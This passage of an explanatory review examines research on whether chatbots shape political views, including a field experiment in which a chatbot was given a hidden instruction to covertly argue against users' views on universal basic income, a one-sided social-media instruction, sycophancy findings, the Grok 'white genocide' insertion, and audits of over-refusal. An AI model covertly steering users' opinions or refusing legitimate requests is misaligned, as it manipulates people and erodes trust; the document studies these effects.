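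The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Melumad and Yun's experiments were large enough to detect small effects, while the one by Yu and colleagues was not. The tasks also differed, and someone can list three arguments about bottled water without understanding them well enough to advise a friend.

In another experiment, Matthias Stadler, Maria Bannert and Michael Sailer assigned 91 students to use either ChatGPT or Google to research a contested scientific question, the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen. According to *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, the ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, while the Google users engaged with the research in more depth. The ChatGPT users also gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. But their recommendations and reasons were no more alike than those of the Google users, so this small study found no sign that ChatGPT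 had narrowed the range of views.

### How people can know more facts and fewer arguments

People learn facts from chatbots. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials run in Britain for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, then researched two of the four topics and rated the statements again. In the main trial, 1,147 people used either a search engine or one of three chatbots.

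Researching a topic made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, whichever tool they used. It improved their ability to tell true from false by 0.26 on the researchers' measure. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that improvement by 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users. In *Search or Chat?*, chatbot users took longer, so the extra time there may have been due to the task or the particular chatbot.

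The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a worry beyond false beliefs, that people who get a "single, fluent answer" instead of a list of sources will end up with narrower perspectives. The trials tested whether people believed true and false statements, but not how many arguments or positions they could name, so the trials don't show whether chatbots narrow people's perspectives.

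Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generating the Past* that people did better on factual questions after reading AI summaries than after reading human-written text. Their larger experiment seems to have used the same participants and the same historical summaries, from Wikipedia and GPT-4o, as Shu and colleagues' study of opinions. Participants answered three factual questions after reading about each event. Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations (SD) higher than Wikipedia readers, so the average AI reader did better than about 68 percent of Wikipedia readers. The AI summaries had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which may explain the difference. A smaller experiment found the same advantage for an AI summary over an expert's blog post, but in that experiment the researchers had told the model which facts to include.

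Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries also outscored Wikipedia readers, so a person can learn facts well from a slanted text while the slant affects their opinion. The quiz could not detect omissions, because the researchers chose questions that a reader could answer from any version.

A person can learn more facts about a debate but fewer of the arguments. Suppose a debate about rent control involves ten important facts and six arguments. One tenant uses a search engine and skims pages by a landlords' association, a tenants' union and an economist. Because these sources disagree, the tenant comes across five of the arguments, but the pages are long and the tenant remembers only four of the facts. Another tenant reads one clear chatbot answer, which gives three arguments and eight facts, and remembers all three arguments and seven of the facts. The second tenant would do better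 on a quiz on the facts but would know fewer sides of the debate.

None of these experiments tested the same people on both facts and arguments, so it isn't clear how often this happens. The tenant who searched might also have stopped after the first page. Search engines increasingly put an AI summary above their results, which makes them more like chatbots.

### Whether AI makes people more alike

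If everyone learned the same positions, a population could know fewer positions overall even though each person knew as many as before. The way companies train chatbots contributes to this. A model trained only to predict text may answer the same question differently each time. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that later training leads models to combine several of those answers into one longer answer. An individual user may then see more views than before, but different users are more likely to see the same ones.

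There is good evidence that AI help makes writing more uniform. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI made individual stories more creative but more similar to each other, and in which people who brainstormed with AI produced a narrower range of ideas.

More uniform writing doesn't show that people think more alike. In 2023, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that argumentative essays written with help from InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, were more similar to each other than essays written without help. But the similarity came mainly from the text the model supplied, and the sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as those in essays written without help. Readers of the InstructGPT essays would still encounter a narrower range of arguments.

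AI advice can also make people's decisions more alike. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people's choices converged after they consulted an AI, even though it tended to support what they already believed. This was probably because they learned something useful from it. If one choice is better, people who started with different beliefs will move towards it as they learn more, and nothing valuable is lost. Choices converged less when the AI was more sycophantic. These findings may not carry over to questions of values, such as whether tenants' security matters more than owners' rights, because there may be no better choice to converge on.

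People can also reach agreement because they have heard more arguments. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people thought through a policy question with an AI before discussing it in a group. Before the discussion, 30.1 percent of them changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17.4 percent of a control group. By the end of the discussion, average opinions had moved by about the same amount in every condition, so the AI did not seem to have steered people in a particular direction. The researchers suggest that the reflection may have helped groups reach deeper agreement. They measured agreement by the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group, which can shrink even as everyone learns about more positions.

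### The lock-in hypothesis

Models are trained on people's writing, which increasingly includes ideas people got from models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief, because users count the same evidence twice. They treat a model's answer as independent confirmation when it partly repeats what users like them wrote earlier.

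A simplified example with invented figures shows how this could work. Suppose that rent control reduces new building by 10 percent, but that people's estimates average 5 percent, with an SD of 8 percentage points. A model trained on their writing answers "5 percent", and each person moves halfway towards that answer. The average is still 5 percent, but the SD has fallen to 4 points. The company then trains a new model on what people write now. After three rounds, the SD is 1 point:

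8 → 4 → 2 → 1

Almost everyone now agrees on a figure that is half the true one. Nobody has learned anything new about housing, even though their agreement looks like strong evidence. New evidence from outside the loop, such as a study of actual building rates, could correct the error if it had enough influence on people and models.

The paper supports the hypothesis with a mathematical model and simulations in which the diversity of knowledge and values shrinks. These show that lock-in follows from certain assumptions, especially that people trust the AI too much, but not that real users behave this way. The same caution applies to *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which simulates groups whose members talk to each other and to an AI. Models personalised to each user influenced group opinion most, and neutral models least. Neutral models had more influence in like-minded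 groups, possibly because the models introduced a view that nobody in the group held.

The human evidence for lock-in comes from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The range of concepts in these conversations fell around the release of new versions of the model. The researchers describe this as "partially supporting" their hypothesis. But a new version can attract different users or encourage existing users to try different tasks. If many people started using ChatGPT for programming after an upgrade, the range of concepts could shrink without anyone's beliefs changing. A stronger test would be to follow the same people over time and ask them which positions they know.

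## Do these effects appear in ordinary use?

In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose a political topic and pay people to discuss it. Ordinary users choose their own topics, so a chatbot can influence their politics only if politics comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving people a working chatbot to use for their own purposes. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a tenth as much effect on opinions as one overt conversation.

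### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences to this one. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to it, partly through paid tasks such as planning a trip.

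The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view when the topic fitted | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued against the person's view |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |

The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because many Americans have no firm view on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The covert chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against UBI with supporters and for it with opponents. It could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. A second model checked these mentions, and the system deleted the last paragraph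 of a reply if it contained a mention that seemed forced. Participants in every group received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI. Being assigned to the covert chatbot shifted answers by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD, so assignment may have had no effect, and a large effect is very unlikely. The overt conversation shifted answers by 0.36 SD, or about half a point.

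The researchers also treated one of the questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. Covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the overt conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The gap between the groups did not widen from week to week, though it should have if small nudges added up. In seven weekly surveys, the estimated effect stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD. Much of the contact came near the end, which weakens this evidence against a build-up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned UBI, so there was little for the early surveys to detect.

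### Rare contact and weak messages

The covert group averaged about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot brought up UBI in about 3.4 percent of them. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter it. When that didn't happen, they added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested questions about money to its home page, for all three groups so that the comparison stayed fair. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen a mention of UBI. Without the additions, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

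Even the mentions that people met did not always argue the assigned side clearly. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share who had at least one properly persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone else, the effect on the people it reached was:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The upper end of the confidence interval for this estimate is 0.136 SD, which is still less than half the overt effect. Rare contact therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the remaining factor of about five must come from the messages or their timing.

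In a typical covert conversation that raised UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Someone who met the message twice would have read about 108 words in eight weeks, half as many as in the single overt chat. If persuasion rose in proportion to the number of words, that person would have moved by about 0.18 SD. The estimate is well below that, at 0.07 SD, so length alone doesn't fully explain the difference either.

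Part of the remaining difference could be due to the effect fading over time. The researchers measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, but someone in the covert group might have read about UBI weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation suited to UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect of assignment was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD after the same adjustment for contact. Among those who had one in the previous seven days, it was 0.059 SD. These comparisons fit an effect that wears off quickly, but they are only suggestive because people who use a chatbot the day before a survey may differ from others.

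Velez and colleagues used each participant's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often universal basic income (UBI) would come up. The third of participants predicted to discuss it most had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to discuss it least, but the first group's opinions did not change more than the second's.

The quality of the arguments may matter too. The covert chatbot had more trouble arguing against UBI in passing than for it, and often conceded the policy's benefits before expressing doubt. It moved UBI supporters 0.022 SD against the policy and opponents 0.057 SD towards it. In the overt conversations, supporters moved more than opponents (0.42 SD versus 0.22 SD), so they were evidently open to persuasion when the chatbot had room to make its case.

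### A one-sided account of social media

Before the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test of something closer to an ordinary slanted answer. They randomly gave participants' chatbots one of two hidden instructions about social media and mental health. One was to present the benefits and not volunteer any harms, and the other was to give both sides roughly equal weight. They then paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot.

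People who got the one-sided account were 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than those who got the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD. It then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks and by nine weeks had shrunk to 0.03 SD, which could be due to chance. Most experiments on slanted answers stop on the day of the conversation, so this is useful evidence that a single slanted discussion can have a small effect that lasts about a month and then largely disappears.

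People who got the one-sided account agreed less that scientists see social media as harmful, by 0.19 SD at first and by about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. The chatbot had instructions to draw on research that found little or no harm, so people may have inferred a scientific consensus from the studies it mentioned. Beliefs about what scientists think differ from beliefs about which opinions one's neighbours tolerate, but the result shows that a selective answer can change what a person thinks others believe. This change can last after much of the shift in overall attitude has faded.

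The researchers did not preregister this test. They told participants to raise the topic, so the test estimates the effect of a slanted answer once someone has asked the question, but not how often people ask it.

### How often people raise politics

The most detailed figures are about the use of Claude. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data that Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026, and found that politics and public records were the main subject of about half a percent of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week in September, using both a narrow and a broad definition of politics. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day in November.

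| Type of conversation | Share in September | Share on Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | More than 5% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | Not reported |

At the September rates, a person who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year on politics, broadly defined to include schoolwork on public policy and help with government services. Two or three of those would be about elections. These are averages, and many people will have none while a few have hundreds. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21 percent of US adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

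Individual issues come up even less often. On Velez and colleagues' platform, 0.7 percent of conversations concerned the war in Iran, 0.3 percent immigration and 0.04 percent abortion. A company that wanted to add arguments about abortion to relevant conversations could do so in about one in 2,500 conversations.

Refusals of political requests are probably rare for the same reason. In September, about one in 50,000 Claude conversations contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. Claude may also refuse legitimate requests, as audits have found, but Anthropic's figures don't include those.

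But political use rises around elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the political share of conversations by about 20 percent. On Election Day, the share of conversations about elections or voting was roughly ten times what it had been in September. In 2024, election-related activity made up just over 1 percent of all use of Anthropic's products in the weeks before the vote, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. That figure includes software built on Claude, so it isn't a clean baseline for measuring growth.

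Most people who asked chatbots about the November election wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, who has run many of the experiments on AI persuasion, did this before a school board election. He gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics agreed with his choices.

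In experiments, chatbots and search engines have moved opinions most when people knew little about the subject. A voter in a judicial race may learn most of what they know about the candidates from a chatbot's answer. The yearly average therefore understates how much a slanted answer could influence people just before a vote, when they ask about contests they know little about.

### Getting people to talk to a persuasive chatbot

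*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments test only the second step, but a political campaign that builds its own chatbot also has to find people willing to talk to it.

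Researchers ran advertisements on Meta inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations for about $200. They then offered $1 to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, 73 (less than 1 percent) wrote at least two messages. In an earlier survey experiment, a conversation with a chatbot had raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points when measured a month later. Even if the advertisement reached 130 million adults, the same response rate and effect would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra supporters.

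Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with video advertisements. The published version gives $75 as the upper figure, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* But the comparison strongly favours the chatbot. It assumes that a chatbot is as persuasive in real life as in an experiment, while a video keeps only 1 percent of its effect. That was the lowest estimate from any of the 12 experts they consulted. The median expert said 14 percent. At 5 cents a view and an effect of 5 percentage points in the experiment, this gives:

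cost per voter = $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

On that assumption, video advertisements are several times cheaper than chatbots. The newer models in Chen and colleagues' later comparison outperformed campaign advertisements, but that doesn't make people any more likely to start a conversation with a chatbot.

A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to recruit anyone, but it has the same problem Velez and colleagues had, that users seldom bring up the subject it wants to discuss.

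### Trust and suspicion

People who use the same chatbot for months may come to trust it more than survey participants trust an unfamiliar one. In *Tailored to you*, 992 participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. With each session, they felt 0.19 SD closer to it on average and rated it 0.15 SD more competent. They also became more willing to take its advice.

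Personalisation mattered less than repetition. People felt no closer to versions of the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations or used answers from a survey than to a version with no personal information. At first, people were less inclined to take advice from the personalised versions, perhaps because a chatbot acting as though it knew them felt intrusive.

Everyone in the study used a chatbot and each day had a new topic, so the topics may account for some of the change. The researchers didn't ask about politics. But after five days, people in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, which could matter for political influence. Other people are one reason a chatbot's influence fades, so a user who consults them less may hear fewer corrections.

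In Velez and colleagues' experiment, trust in the chatbot also rose during the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Covert persuasion had a larger estimated effect on people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 SD) than on those who didn't (0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some users sensed what the covert chatbot was doing. Its users agreed more strongly than the control group that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). These differences are all smaller than 0.15 points on a five-point scale, so most people probably noticed little. Their trust in the chatbot did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. However, participants were earning money for their conversations and had learned at sign-up that they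 might see persuasive material, so real users would have less reason to keep chatting and less warning of persuasion.

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users noticed almost immediately because the claims were irrelevant to their questions and Grok posted many of its replies publicly on X. The episode is weak evidence that people would notice a subtler slant in private conversations, because the news can only report the cases that someone notices.

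Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to make covert persuasion both effective and undetected. To have more effect, its chatbot would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make users more suspicious. In their experiment, people rated the overt chat 1.28 SD more biased than a chat about autumn. Their reasoning is convincing for arguments inserted into unrelated conversations, but it applies less to a slanted answer about a subject the user raised, because such an answer doesn't look out of place. In several experiments on slanted text, most people didn't notice the slant.

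### What the field experiment leaves open

Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than in practice. Many people have no fixed opinion on universal basic income, and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Payments kept participants talking, and the suggested questions steered some of them towards economics. Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect if the topic were abortion or a heated election.

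Other features of the experiment may have made an effect harder to find. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the model to be more persuasive, though such training has worked in other experiments. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand, and they knew they were in a study. They were also more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in general. Velez and colleagues cancelled the second of two final surveys because the first had found such a small effect, so the experiment did not measure how long either the covert or the overt shift lasted.

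The experiment is also a poor test of De Cock's worry. The covert chatbot answered people's questions normally and sometimes added a sentence or two about UBI. It didn't refuse political requests or leave positions out of its answers. A slant across all political topics would reach users every time they raised politics, so the chatbot wouldn't need to find a chance to bring up a particular issue. But outside auditors would also have far more answers in which to detect the slant.

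The surveys measured support for UBI, but not which other policies people could name or which opinions they thought respectable. The covert chatbot argued against UBI, but its instructions required it to explain what UBI is before naming it, so some people who had never heard of the policy might have learned that it exists.

### Small effects on many people

Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Free Systems similarly argues that a small share of chatbot use can still amount to many conversations about politics. At half a percent, every 100 million conversations include 500,000 about politics. When its author advised Facebook, executives there often pointed out that only about 6 percent of what users saw in their feeds was political. Many people thought that a service with billions of users could still affect elections through that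 small share.

Suppose two million voters in a state use the same chatbot, and it covertly favours one side of a referendum. A shift of 1 percentage point would equal 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close contest. But Velez and colleagues' interval for that shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which corresponds to anything from a loss of 32,000 votes to a gain of 74,000 for the favoured side. Their participants also had more reason to use the chatbot, and more prompting to discuss economics, than most voters would.

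The argument that small effects add up across many users is strongest when one model gives them all the same slant. If two million people each ask a different, slightly biased friend for advice, much of the bias cancels out because the friends lean in different directions, whereas a chatbot they all used would push them the same way. Campaign advertisements also have small effects on large audiences, but opponents can see them and reply, which they can't do with a chatbot's slant until someone notices it. However, chatbots compete with each other and differ in their politics, and anyone can check one for changes by asking it the same questions repeatedly.

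If refusals made users slightly reluctant to voice an opinion, the effect could also add up across many users, as in the spiral of silence. No published experiment appears to have tested whether refusals cause such reluctance.
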